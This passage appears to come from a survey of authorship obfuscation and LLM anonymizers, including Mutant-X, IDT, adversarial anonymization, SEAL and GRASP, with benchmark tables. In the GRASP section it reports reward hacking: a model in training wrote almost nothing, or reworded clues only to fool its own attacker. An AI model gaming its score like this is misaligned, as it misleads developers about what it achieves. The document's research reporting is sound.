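Mutant-X replaced five words and ruined the sentence, but it didn't change the length, the articles or the punctuation. This is typical of the program. When Mahmood and colleagues compared texts before and after successful rewrites, the largest changes were in the share of words that occur only once and in certain letter combinations, such as "ent" and "ver". Articles, prepositions and punctuation hardly changed, and writers also find it hard to notice their own habits in using these.

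JAMDEC changed nearly all of those habits but also changed the meaning. It kept the keyword "short", but in the original the damage takes a short time, while in JAMDEC's version the former partner is "short sighted". It also added a backstory, not in the original, in which someone had hurt him first. The meaning filter did not reject these changes. JAMDEC left the next sentence, about opening accounts in the victim's name, in the writer's own wording, perhaps because no candidate had passed the filters. An attacker with the whole essay would therefore have some unchanged sentences to analyze.

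Mahmood and colleagues give examples of Mutant-X's word substitutions. Some are mild, such as "babies" becoming "infants", but another changed "reputation management toolbox" to "reputation management wrench".

### Results on the classifiers in the original tests

Mahmood and colleagues tested Mutant-X on essays from the 2012 experiment by Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt and on posts from a large collection of blogs. They used two classifiers. One was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, based on features such as function words, punctuation and letter sequences. The other was a neural network that took the words themselves as input. In each test, Mutant-X could query the classifier it had to fool. The table shows how often each classifier identified the correct author before and after rewriting.

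| Texts | Candidates | Random forest | Neural network | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, about 490 words each | 5 | 87% → 23% | 73% → 53% | 20% |
| Essays, about 490 words each | 10 | 69% → 10% | 59% → 25% | 10% |
| Blog posts, about 540 words each | 5 | 93% → 69% | 97% → 85% | 20% |
| Blog posts, about 540 words each | 10 | 87% → 48% | 86% → 41% | 10% |

Mutant-X lowered accuracy in all eight tests, by an average of 37 percentage points, compared with 14 for three of the best entries from an annual competition. However, accuracy fell to about chance only for the random forest on essays. Bloggers may have been harder to hide because the blog classifiers trained on 80 posts per author, while the essay classifiers trained on only 12 essays per author. Successful rewrites had average METEOR scores between 0.48 and 0.55. The test sets were small. Every accuracy for five essayists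 is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests a test set of about 30 essays, so a single essay changes the accuracy by about three percentage points.

Shetty and colleagues used much more text. They grouped bloggers into teenagers and adults and gave the classifier each person's entire blog. Obfuscation lowered its F1 score from 0.88 to 0.32 for age and from 0.75 to 0.39 for sex. Random guessing would score 0.54 and 0.50. The METEOR scores were 0.69 for age and 0.79 for sex, well above those of Mutant-X, although the two programs had different tasks.

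The team also tested whether the program could hide a speaker's identity, using speeches by Barack Obama and Donald Trump as the two candidates. The classifier's F1 fell from 1.00 to 0.00, but METEOR was only 0.29. For example, the program turned Obama's remark about "how our democracy works" into one about "horrible horrible trade deals". The two men's styles are so different that the program had to make drastic changes, and it had little material from which to learn subtler ones because the speech collection was about a fiftieth of the size of the blog collection. The F1 of 0.00 also overstates the protection, because an attacker could reverse the classifier's answers.

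The blog rewrites had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Many changes were harmless, such as "yeh" becoming "ooh", but an adult's "wife" became a "crush", and a teenager's day at "skool" became a day at a "wedding". Shetty and colleagues argue that some of this is unavoidable, because a man who mentions his wife reveals that he is probably an adult, and the program can hide this only by changing what the text says about him.

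JAMDEC's results are harder to interpret. Fisher and colleagues report how much it reduced the share of texts correctly attributed by two classifiers, an ensemble of stylometric classifiers and BertAA, a neural language model adapted to recognize authors. With ten essayists, JAMDEC lowered the ensemble's accuracy by 44 percentage points, but BertAA became slightly more accurate. With five bloggers, accuracy fell by 3 points for the ensemble and 29 for BertAA. With three essayists, it fell by 11 points for the ensemble and 4 for BertAA, or three texts and one text out of 27. On the same texts, GPT-3.5, a much larger model that OpenAI ran on its own servers, lowered accuracy by 23 points for the ensemble and up to 13 for BertAA.

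Fisher and colleagues rank the programs by a task score, the unweighted average of the drop in the classifier's accuracy, a meaning score and a grammar score. A program can therefore rank well without hiding anyone's identity. On the ten-essayist test with BertAA, JAMDEC scored highest, at 0.51 or 0.52 depending on the version, even though both versions made the essayists slightly easier to identify. A program that returned every text unchanged would probably have scored higher, because its accuracy drop would be zero and its meaning score nearly perfect.

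*StyleRemix* reports better overall results than several earlier methods on four kinds of text, including presidential speeches and fiction, in both automatic and human evaluations. The speeches and fiction are by authors chosen because they wrote on similar subjects, which makes the test of style stricter.

### Hiding a trait while keeping the point of a review

Most of these programs try to preserve the whole meaning of a text, but a writer may care about only part of it. Someone reviewing a florist, for example, may mainly want readers to see that the review is positive. IDT (Faustini, Tonni and colleagues, 2025) changes a review so that one classifier misidentifies a personal trait of the writer while another still predicts the rating correctly.

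IDT has its own pair of classifiers, one for the trait and one for the rating. For each text, it identifies the words that push each classifier toward its answer. It keeps the words that matter for the rating and replaces some of those that matter only for the trait with words of similar meaning and the same part of speech. IDT then picks the version that misleads its trait classifier most strongly. The researchers then test that version on a separate classifier, which represents the attacker.

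In one review, a customer writes that her sister's flowers arrived in "lovely condition". The attacking classifier labeled the writer a woman with a score of 0.97. After IDT changed "sister" to "wife" and "lovely" to "lush", the classifier labeled the writer a man with a score of 0.99. The review is still positive, but it now contains a false statement about the writer's family. In another review, IDT changed the writer's "cats" to "dudes".

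Faustini and colleagues counted a rewrite as a success if the attacker got the trait wrong and the rating stayed the same. They used only texts that the classifiers had labeled correctly. IDT succeeded on 62% of reviews for the writer's country, 45% for sex and 44% for age. Nearly every rewrite kept the original rating. For native language, IDT succeeded on 45% of sentences by learners of English. ChatGPT, given a simple instruction, succeeded on 80% but changed far more of the text. Human judges gave IDT's rewritten reviews 3.80 out of 5 for grammar and fluency, compared with 4.16 for the originals.

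An ordinary reviewer couldn't easily train IDT, which used 100,000 labeled reviews for the sex classifier alone. The method also hides one trait at a time. It wouldn't help the florist's customer if the danger were someone matching the review to her other posts.

### Imitating another person

A writer can also ask a language model to make a text sound like someone else. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, tested this with GPT-4o. They gave the model samples of each target author's writing and asked it to rewrite another author's text in the target's style. They tried four kinds of prompt, from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model wrote several plans and voted on them, then wrote several drafts and voted on those. The target authors came from collections of office emails, text messages and tweets,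 each with between 46 and 76 writers.

Zeng and Nini ran six authorship verification methods, which test whether a particular person wrote a text rather than choosing an author from a list of candidates. Each method gave a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if the evidence favors the target author, negative if it favors someone else and close to zero if it is inconclusive. For the tweets, the methods compared about 500 words and punctuation marks of disputed text with 2,000 from writing known to be the target author's.

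Most of the ratios were negative in all three collections. One neural method, AdHominem, often gave inconclusive results, but the others usually rejected the imitations. The elaborate prompts did no better overall than the single-sentence prompt. Some methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than real texts by other people. On the emails, the correct rejection rate of LUAR, another neural method, was 69% higher in relative terms for the imitations than for the real texts.

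Zeng and Nini think GPT-4o's vocabulary is part of the reason. People reuse their favorite words and phrases, but GPT-4o's texts were more varied than the target authors' own under every prompt tested. A method that looks for a person's habitual phrases will therefore find too few of them. The neural methods may also have detected general signs of machine writing.

Imitating someone's writing can be hard even for a person who knows them well. In an older case described in the same paper, a man who had murdered his wife sent emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists could still tell his writing from hers because he put the semicolons in different grammatical positions.

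Despite these failures at imitation, rewriting may still hide the original writer. Concealment requires only that the attacker not recognize the real writer, so the text doesn't have to pass as the work of another particular person. Zeng and Nini tested only whether the result matched the person GPT-4o was imitating, not whether it still matched the author of the source text. GPT-4o's varied vocabulary might even help to hide the source author's habits, although it could also reveal that a machine had rewritten the text.

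Results also depend on the type of test. A classifier with a closed set of candidates must choose one of them, so even a poor imitation can lead it to choose the wrong person. In 2012, classifiers attributed many amateur imitations of Cormac McCarthy to McCarthy himself when he was among the candidates. A verification method can reject a candidate without having to choose another.

### When the attacker uses a different classifier

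Mutant-X had a large advantage in its main tests because it could query the classifier it had to fool. Mahmood and colleagues therefore took the rewrites that had worked so well on the random forest and tested them on other classifiers. All the results below are for five essayists.

| Attacker's classifier | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The random forest that guided Mutant-X | 87% | 23% |
| Support vector machine, same features | 90% | 90% |
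| Random forest, different features | 77% | 63% |
| Support vector machine, different features | 63% | 73% |
| Neural network | 73% | 77% |
| Vote among six classifiers | 93% | 90% |

Mutant-X lost almost all of its protection against other classifiers. The most informative result came from a support vector machine that used the same features as the random forest and still named the right author 90% of the time. Mutant-X had changed those features enough to cross the random forest's boundary between two authors, but it had not removed the evidence of authorship in them.

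The program stops at its first success, which probably makes this worse because the text ends up only just across one classifier's boundary. *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation* (2021) runs Mutant-X through all its rounds and tests different classifiers as its guide. Fisher and colleagues cite this work as evidence that an ensemble is a better guide than a single classifier.

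Obfuscators can also work without a guiding classifier. *Heuristic Authorship Obfuscation* (2019) rewrites a text until its mix of short letter sequences is far enough from the author's usual mix, while trying to reduce text quality as little as possible. It defeated several verification methods, although an attacker who measures something other than letter sequences might still succeed.

A4NT worked better against new classifiers than Mutant-X did. Shetty and colleagues trained ten new age classifiers with various neural designs. On text rewritten by A4NT, their average F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.53, about the level of random guessing, though the best still reached 0.62. A4NT learned how teenagers' and adults' writing differs from millions of sentences, so its changes may depend less on the quirks of one classifier. But all ten classifiers were neural networks trained for the same task on the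 same collection of blogs, so they were more alike than the classifiers in the Mutant-X test.

IDT falls in between. When Faustini and colleagues replaced the attacking classifier with one built on a different language model, IDT's success rate fell from 62% to 39% for country and from 45% to 26% for sex. They also asked a small version of ChatGPT to guess the traits. It was right about the writer's sex in 67% of original reviews and 58% of rewritten ones. Its accuracy on native language rose slightly, from 19% to 21%. The original and rewritten sets contained different texts, so small differences may not mean much, but there is no sign that the rewriting hid the writers' native language from ChatGPT.

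All these tests used static attackers. *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation* (2022) tests Mutant-X against an adaptive attacker, which is trained on the obfuscator's output.

Changing a fixed classifier's answer therefore shows only that the rewriting sufficiently altered the features that classifier relied on. The text may still point to its author, and much of the remaining evidence is in its content rather than its style. By design, Mutant-X leaves names unchanged and JAMDEC preserves keywords. Both versions of the identity theft passage warn about a former partner who knows enough to open accounts in the victim's name, and they make their points in the same order. If only one of the five essayists had written about identity theft before, a reader could identify the author from the subject alone.

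## Language-model anonymizers tested on attribute inference

Anonymizers that use large language models focus on clues that style obfuscators mostly leave unchanged, such as a mention of a ferry or an exam. Most of these anonymizers build on adversarial anonymization, which Staab and colleagues introduced in a 2024 paper.

### The attack-and-edit loop

Adversarial anonymization uses one language model to infer personal attributes from a text and another to edit the text. The same model can also do both, given different instructions.

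1. The user chooses the traits to hide, such as age, sex, location and occupation.
2. The inference model reads the text. For each trait it writes out its reasoning, gives its three best guesses and rates its certainty from 1 to 5.
3. The editing model receives the text along with these inferences and rewrites the passages behind them.
4. The new text goes back to step 2. The loop ends when the inference model can no longer infer any of the traits, or after a fixed number of rounds.

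The loop starts with the original text, x₀. Round t produces guesses Aₜ = Infer(xₜ) and a new text xₜ₊₁ = Edit(xₜ, Aₜ), and the loop stops when Aₜ is empty. Both models are given only the current version of the text, so the inference model is in the same position as a real attacker, who never sees the original. But the editing model can't compare later versions with the original, so small losses of meaning may add up.

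The instructions require the editing model to change as little as possible and to generalize details rather than invent them. It may change "My husband and I" to "my partner and I" or just "I", but not to "my wife and I". Other systems deliberately insert false traits instead.

Here is how two rounds might go for the tired nurse's comment. The guesses and edits are invented.

| Round | Guesses and the clues behind them | Comment after editing |
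|---|---|---|
| 1 | a nurse (stated); western Scotland ("ferry", "Highers"); 40 to 55 (youngest child is about 17) | "I work shifts and I'm on nights all month. My trip home was delayed again so I got in just as my youngest left to sit her exams... pure done in, so I am!!" |
| 2 | Glasgow area ("pure done in, so I am"); 35 to 55 (youngest child is old enough for exams) | "I work shifts and I'm on nights all month. My trip home was delayed again so I got in just as my family were heading out... completely worn out!!" |

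The dialect gets attention only in round 2, when it is the best remaining clue to the location. The three dots and the doubled exclamation mark survive both rounds because they don't point to any trait on the list. They could still help someone match the comment to the nurse's other posts.

A worked example in the 2024 paper shows how hard it can be to hide a trait. A 45-year-old jokes about the hair, neon windbreakers and shoulder pads of their school days. GPT-4 guessed an age of 43, 44 or 45 from the original text, and 38, 40 or 42 after one edit. A second edit removed the Spice Girls but kept the windbreakers and shoulder pads, and the guesses rose to 42, 45 or 48. They dropped to 28, 32 and 35 only after a third edit, which turned the clothes into "certain fashion choices" and left little of the joke.

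### Results on real comments

Staab and colleagues tested 13 language models on 426 Reddit profiles from their dataset, none longer than about 700 words, with 863 labeled traits. GPT-4 acted as the attacker, inferring traits from the final texts. When GPT-4 also did the anonymizing, its accuracy as an attacker fell from 86.7% on the original comments to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. After masking with Microsoft's Azure tool, which replaces words with asterisks, its accuracy was 66.3%. The tool's output had a utility score of 0.76, lower than that of GPT-4's rewrites even after five rounds.

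Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters anonymized text nearly as well as GPT-4, and larger models generally gave better protection for the same loss of utility. Dipper, a model built to paraphrase rather than anonymize, barely reduced inference accuracy despite a large loss of utility. This fits the finding that people who only paraphrased their comments mostly failed to hide anything.

Showing GPT-4 the guesses about a writer's traits makes a large difference. Five rounds of editing without them protected writers less than two rounds of the full loop, and the final gap was about 10 percentage points. A writer who uses a chatbot will therefore probably be better protected by asking it to guess their traits and then remove the clues it cited than by just asking it to anonymize the text.

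The attacker still got about 45% of the locations right after three rounds. This figure combines labels of different precision, so splitting them by precision gives a better picture of how well the anonymizer hid location.

| Anonymizer | Country | State | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 59.2% | 14.3% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4, one round | 61.8% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4, two rounds | 46.1% | 0% | 4.1% |
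| GPT-4, three rounds | 46.1% | 0% | 1.3% |

After three rounds, the attacker could rarely name the city but still got the country right almost half the time. References to a city tend to be specific and easy to cut, while clues to a country can run through a whole text. Hiding the city matters more for most writers, because knowing that someone is American still leaves hundreds of millions of candidates. Revealing the country is a greater risk for someone from a very small one, where there are far fewer candidates.

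Sex can also be hard to hide because the subject of a text can suggest it. In one case, the loop removed every statement that the writer was a woman, but the text still discussed which shade of lipstick she liked, and the model guessed her sex correctly. Editing can't do much about that unless the writer is willing to drop the subject.

The researchers tested whether people would accept such rewrites by asking 50 participants to rate 200 anonymized versions of synthetic comments. Half came from Azure and half from the first three rounds of GPT-4's loop, and five people rated each version. Participants judged each rewrite on its own before comparing it with the original.

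| Question (scores from 0 to 1) | Azure | GPT-4 loop |
|---|---|---|
| Is it readable? | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Does it keep the original meaning? | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Is it typical of online text? | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| Would it do as a replacement? | 0.37 | 0.93 |

The preference is clear, but these numbers slightly overstate how well the loop did. They use the median of each text's five ratings, which for a yes-or-no question is the majority's answer, so 0.93 means that most raters accepted the rewrite in 93% of cases. The average of all the answers was 0.80, compared with 0.43 for Azure. A text full of asterisks is also easy to beat, and the study did not include human edits for comparison.

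### Keeping what the writer wants to say

The same participants' score for preserved meaning fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three. In one comment, an architect compared growing up in Stockholm with life in a Colorado farm town. The loop turned this into "growing up in one place was a whole different ballgame than another", which reads smoothly but loses the comparison that was the reason for writing the comment.

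Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* that how an anonymizer treats a detail should depend on why the writer included it. Their system, IntentAnony, uses a language model to infer the purpose of a text, such as sharing information or expressing a feeling. It then groups the clues that support each inference, so "ferry", "Highers" and the dialect would be grouped as evidence for Scotland. Based on the setting and the writer's purpose, it decides how much the text may reveal about each trait, from almost no change to a complete ban. It then rewrites the text, removing clues that don't serve the purpose and keeping or blurring those that do. If the nurse were posting in a thread about unreliable ferries, IntentAnony should keep the mention of the ferry and remove the exam.

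Shen and colleagues compared IntentAnony with adversarial anonymization, using DeepSeek V3.2 for both. On synthetic Reddit conversations, the two methods hid personal traits about equally well, reducing the attacker's accuracy from 65.0% to 35.3% with IntentAnony and 36.5% with adversarial anonymization. IntentAnony scored much higher for preserving meaning (0.96 against 0.83). On SynthPAI, the collection of comments by invented people, IntentAnony again preserved more meaning (0.98 against 0.85), but the attacker's accuracy was 41.0%, compared with 33.4% for adversarial anonymization.

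Some of that difference is deliberate, since IntentAnony keeps clues that it predicts the writer needs. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how accurately the model infers the writer's purpose. Someone using a chatbot can avoid the guesswork by telling it which details must stay.

### Anonymizers small enough to run at home

A writer who uses a hosted model to anonymize text must first send it the original. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) call this a privacy paradox in *Look Twice before You Leap*. Repeated inference and rewriting arguably makes the problem worse, because the inference model writes out its guesses about the writer's age, job and home, so the company's computers handle a profile as well as the text.

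A model on the writer's own computer avoids this, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama that nearly matched GPT-4 is too large for most home machines. Smaller models do worse. Staab and colleagues found that models with about 7 billion parameters had trouble even following the prompt's format. In Duan and colleagues' test of the loop, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 hid traits well but reduced expressive comments to vague summaries.

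**SEAL.** One remedy is to train a small model on a larger model's outputs. In *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025) had GPT-4o run the loop for up to three rounds on comments by 275 of SynthPAI's invented people. GPT-4o also scored each version for utility. This produced a series of versions of each comment, with a record of which traits GPT-4o could still infer from each one.

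Llama 3 8B then learned from these chains in two stages. In the fine-tuning stage, it learned to turn version i of a comment into a later version j whenever

p(j) > p(i) and u(j) ≥ u(i)

Here u is the average utility score and p ranks privacy, first by how few traits the attacker inferred and then by how low its confidence was. Training therefore excluded any GPT-4o edit that did not improve privacy or that reduced utility. The small model also learned to infer traits and score rewrites, so it can run the whole loop by itself.

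In the second stage, called direct preference optimization, the model saw pairs of rewrites of the same text x. One of them, w, was more private than the other, l, and at least as useful. Training minimized the average of

L = −log σ( β × [ log(π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)) − log(π(l|x) / π₀(l|x)) ] )

where π is the probability that the model now gives to a rewrite, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the better rewrite becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

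Kim and colleagues tested SEAL on comments by the 25 invented people they had held back, with GPT-4 as the attacker. GPT-4's accuracy was 62.5% on the unedited comments and 43.4% after GPT-4o anonymized them in the original loop. SEAL reduced it to 39.1% after one round and 26.3% after three. On 500 harder texts, in which the clues were spread through the whole passage, accuracy started at 84.6%. GPT-4o reduced it to 56.8%, and SEAL reduced it to 60.9% after one round and 50.5% after three.

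The small student model thus overtook its teacher, but its rewrites preserved less of the original meaning. On the easier comments, SEAL's score for preserved meaning fell from 0.83 after one round to 0.67 after three, compared with 0.86 for GPT-4o. SEAL changed "Debugging life like it's faulty code!" to "Figuring things out like they're puzzles to be solved!", which hides that the writer is a programmer but loses the joke. Age was an exception to the general improvement. GPT-4 guessed it correctly for 40.6% of the original comments and 45.5% of SEAL's third-round rewrites, perhaps because it fell back on a typical age when it had no evidence.

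**GRASP.** SEAL can only learn from rewrites that GPT-4o happened to produce. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, start from the same fine-tuned kind of model, Llama 3.1 8B, but replace the preference stage with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things out and receives a score. For each comment, it writes eight versions. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model attacks and judges them, and training makes the versions that beat the group's average more likely. The score for a version is

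R = 0.9 × [ 0.7 × (1 − k/n) + 0.3 × (1 − c) ] + 0.1 × u

where n is the number of traits to hide, k is the number that the attacker still guesses with confidence, c is its average confidence in those guesses, and u is utility. A version gets −1 instead if its utility is below 0.55, or if it is less than half or more than twice as long as the original.

Suppose there are eight traits to hide. One version still allows two confident guesses, with an average confidence of 0.6, and has a utility of 0.9, so it scores 0.67. Another allows only one guess, with the same confidence, but has a utility of 0.6. It scores 0.72, so the training favors it even though it lost far more of the text. GRASP therefore follows the balance between privacy and utility that its designers chose, rather than finding the best one.

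The details of the score matter because a model in training will exploit any weakness in it. Without the length limits, the model learned to write almost nothing. When the score penalized only correct guesses, the model learned to keep a clue but reword it until its own attacker guessed wrong. GLM-5, a stronger model, often inferred the attribute anyway. Its accuracy on the hard texts was 43.0%, compared with 37.7% when training penalized every confident guess, right or wrong.

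The next table shows GLM-5's accuracy at inferring traits and its score for preserved meaning. For SEAL and GRASP, the table gives both the round with the best trade-off and the most private round.

| Anonymizer | Main set: accuracy | Main set: meaning | Hard set: accuracy | Hard set: meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 1.00 | 78.1% | 1.00 |
| Azure | 61.0% | 0.94 | 73.4% | 0.90 |
| Loop with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.7% | 0.75 | 46.5% | 0.72 |
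| Loop with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.76 | 45.4% | 0.68 |
| SEAL, best trade-off | 26.2% | 0.60 | 42.0% | 0.57 |
| SEAL, most private | 24.4% | 0.47 | 36.9% | 0.45 |
| GRASP, best trade-off | 26.0% | 0.61 | 37.9% | 0.48 |
| GRASP, most private | 19.5% | 0.42 | 33.2% | 0.36 |

The small models reduce the attacker's accuracy more than Gemini and Claude do, but they also lose more utility. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh compute an overall score by subtracting the share of utility a method loses from the share of the attacker's accuracy it removes. On the main set, GRASP scores 0.396, SEAL 0.368 and Claude 0.292. On the hard set, Gemini (0.301) and Claude (0.299) score slightly higher than GRASP (0.294). The Gemini and Claude models are from 2025 and were designed to be fast and cheap, so we can't infer from these results how GRASP would compare with the best models of 2026.

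GRASP's lead over SEAL is also less secure than the table suggests. When Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh tested the effect of each component, their complete version of GRASP scored 0.353 on the main set, below SEAL's 0.368, although it stayed ahead on the hard set. GLM-5 also inferred birthplaces more often after GRASP's most private round of rewriting (50% of cases) than before rewriting (32%), but the main set appears to contain fewer than 30 birthplaces, so the increase may be due to chance.

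In one example, a writer complains that "rent eats up most of my paycheck these days", which suggests a low income. SEAL's version was "a significant amount of funds is being allocated to a particular area", which does not sound like something a person would post. GRASP's version was "It can be expensive to pay for a place to live". Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh consider this faithful to the original. It is readable, but it turns the writer's complaint about their own life into a general remark about housing.

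GRASP takes about 14 seconds per full round on a single graphics processor, which is slow but tolerable for an occasional post. It covers only the eight traits in its training data, so a user would have to retrain it to hide others, such as an illness or a political opinion. *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama with a score that also discourages an unusual writing style.

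**Checking the attacker's guesses.** Duan and colleagues leave the small model as it is and add a step to the loop. They noticed that a small inference model often reports clues that are trivial or don't exist, and that the editing model then dutifully removes them. They describe the waste in economic terms, as a price:

price of a round = utility lost / attacker's accuracy removed

When the inference model produces an imaginary clue, editing the text to remove it loses some utility and gains no privacy, so the utility lost per unit of privacy gained has no upper limit. RLAA therefore has the same small model check each clue before the text is edited. This checker, called an arbitrator, rates a clue's validity as high, medium, low or invalid. The editing model receives only the clues that pass, and the loop stops when none do. The method relies on claims being easier to check than to come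 up with. It needs no training, and a compressed model takes up about 4 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many home computers have.

The researchers tested the arbitrator with both a small and a very large model, using synthetic Reddit conversations and real Reddit posts in which people mention a health condition. DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, then tried to infer personal attributes from the rewritten texts and rated how well they preserved the original meaning on a scale from 1 to 10.

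| Anonymizer | Conversations: accuracy | Conversations: meaning | Health posts: accuracy | Health posts: meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 10.0 | 49.4% | 10.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, plain loop | 19.5% | 3.5 | 15.9% | 5.4 |
| Llama 3 8B with arbitrator | 21.3% | 7.1 | 11.4% | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, plain loop | 20.6% | 5.4 | 16.6% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with arbitrator | 20.9% | 7.8 | 14.3% | 7.6 |

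On the conversations, the arbitrator doubled Llama's score for preserving meaning and reduced protection by less than 2 percentage points. With the arbitrator, an 8-billion-parameter model kept more of the meaning than DeepSeek did in the plain loop, for about the same privacy. DeepSeek also improved with the arbitrator, so over-editing isn't limited to small models. Five people compared Llama's rewrites with and without the arbitrator, and they preferred the version with it in 88% of 250 judgments.

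Duan and colleagues had three people check a sample of the arbitrator's decisions. It rejected about 5% of the genuine clues with Llama and about 14% with Qwen2.5 7B. Around 40% of the clues it accepted were false alarms. Missing a genuine clue is the more serious error for the writer because it may reveal a personal attribute, while a false alarm only spoils a phrase. The method is still the most practical local option for someone who has an ordinary computer and doesn't want to train a model.

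### Limits of the benchmarks

These percentages come from different tests, so they are not directly comparable. Duan and colleagues and Shen and colleagues apparently used the same collection of synthetic conversations, yet the attacker's accuracy on the unedited texts was 44.4% in one study and 65.0% in the other. Both papers call the collection PersonalReddit, which is also the name of the real comments in Staab and colleagues' main test. Those comments are not public, so later researchers have had to use the synthetic conversations instead.

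With synthetic comments, researchers know each writer's true attributes and expose no one. But a language model wrote each comment to fit a profile, and the clues can be plain. From a line like "Debugging life like it's faulty code!", it is fairly obvious that the writer is a programmer. Real people reveal themselves less neatly, over several posts and through details that no profile has a field for. SEAL and GRASP also trained and tested on invented people from the same collection, so their results may not carry over to other kinds of writing.

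Most of these tests also use short texts. A SynthPAI comment may be a single sentence, and Staab and colleagues left out profiles longer than about 700 words, though many people have posted far more than that.

Utility scores come mostly from language models, and averaging the scores hides damage to the text. GRASP's most private round on the main set has a utility of 0.683, which is the average of 0.98 for readability, 0.65 for not adding new information and 0.42 for preserving meaning.

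Judges also disagree. On the main set, GPT-4 gave SEAL's second-round rewrites 0.74 for meaning, and GLM-5 gave 0.60. Duan and colleagues' test was harsher still and put SEAL's overall utility on the synthetic conversations at 0.46, possibly because they allowed up to ten rounds. (They list its meaning score as 9.3 out of 10 and its readability as 1.5, but have probably swapped the two, since SEAL's readability is close to perfect in every other test.)

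In Staab and colleagues' study, GPT-4 rated the readability of both kinds of rewrite higher than people did, but the difference was greater for Azure's, so the loop's advantage in readability was probably larger than the automatic scores showed. Neither that study nor Duan and colleagues' asked people to judge rewrites of their own posts. Other readers can judge whether a rewrite means roughly the same thing as the original, but they don't know which details mattered to the writer.

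None of these studies reports a baseline for its privacy scores. After GRASP's most private round on the main set, GLM-5 identified the writer's sex correctly only 25% of the time, while random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. GLM-5 presumably declined to answer in many cases, and an attacker required to answer would do better. Scores also depend on the choice of attacker, and none of the studies told its attackers that the text had been anonymized.

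### Other people in the text

The nurse's comment also mentions a daughter. Suppose that the original reveals five facts about the nurse and two about the daughter, and that after rewriting an attacker can still infer one of the nurse's and both of the daughter's. Protection is 80% if we count only the nurse's facts, 57% (1 − 3/7) if we count all seven facts together, and 40% if we average the two people's rates of 80% and 0%.

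*Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* applies these last two measures to documents that mention several people. Its benchmark, SPIA, contains 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and 531 short synthetic online texts. Annotators identified 1,712 people in them and recorded 7,040 facts about these people, in 15 categories ranging from nationality to passport numbers. In the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to infer these facts from anonymized versions of the judgments and 151 of the online texts.

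The judgments are long and mention about four people each. The researchers set adversarial anonymization to protect only the applicant, the person who brought the case. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran the loop, it protected 47.2% of the facts about applicants but only 36.2% of the facts about everyone. The second figure includes the applicants, so the share for witnesses, relatives and officials must be even lower. Five of the six models tested in the loop protected a larger share of the facts about applicants than of the facts about everyone.

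A much simpler method, instructing the model to find and redact all personal information, worked better on these documents. With GPT-4.1, it protected 67.4% of the facts about everyone, compared with 35.9% for the loop, and 63.8% of the facts about the applicants, compared with 45.0%. However, the redacted judgments were less useful to read. The loop was designed for short posts by a single author, and it doesn't seem to work well on several pages of detailed history.

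On the online texts, the loop came out ahead, and the gap between people reversed. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it protected 78.5% of the facts about the authors and 85.2% of the facts about everyone. Other people mostly appear in such posts through their connection to the author, so one edit can protect both. For example, changing "Married life with Lisa" to "Life with others" hides both Lisa and the author's marriage.

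Masking tools appear far more protective than they are unless they are tested on what an attacker can infer. Longformer, a model trained to find and mask identifying words, fully masked 99.7% of the direct identifiers, such as names, in the judgments, but protected only 33.0% of the facts about the people in them.

SPIA gives every fact equal weight, so a leaked passport number counts the same as a leaked nationality. It also counts facts one at a time and doesn't measure whether the remaining facts together identify someone. Remaining facts about other people can help identify the writer too. An employee who blurs their own job in a complaint but leaves in a manager's title and a colleague's recent promotion may reveal which office the complaint came from.

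## Rewrites that mislead or block the inferring model

Adversarial anonymization takes clues away, so that the attacker's model is left unsure. A rewrite can also add something: false clues that lead the model to a confident wrong answer, or text that makes it decline to answer. Here is how each approach might treat one phrase in the tired nurse's comment. (The answers are hypothetical.)

| Goal | Change to "my youngest left to sit her Highers" | Model's answer about location |
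|---|---|---|
| Leave the attacker unsure | "Highers" becomes "exams" | perhaps Britain, low confidence |
| Make the attacker confidently wrong | "Highers" becomes "A-levels" | England, high confidence |
| Make the model decline to answer | none, but the comment gains some extra text | a refusal |

In all three cases, the writer changes the text before posting it. *Retrieval-Confused Generation is a Good Defender for Privacy Violation Attack* (2025) instead makes the attacked model return wrong traits, so whoever runs that model would presumably have to cooperate.

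### Planting a false trait

Frikha, Walha and colleagues (2025), in *IncogniText*, describe an anonymizer that rewrites a comment as if someone with a different trait had written it.

It uses the same loop of guessing and editing as adversarial anonymization, but gives the editing model a false value for the trait, such as an age of 45 for a 30-year-old. The user picks this value or lets the program draw one at random. The editing model changes clues to fit the false value instead of removing them, and may also be given the true value. The loop ends as soon as the guess is wrong, or after a fixed number of rounds.

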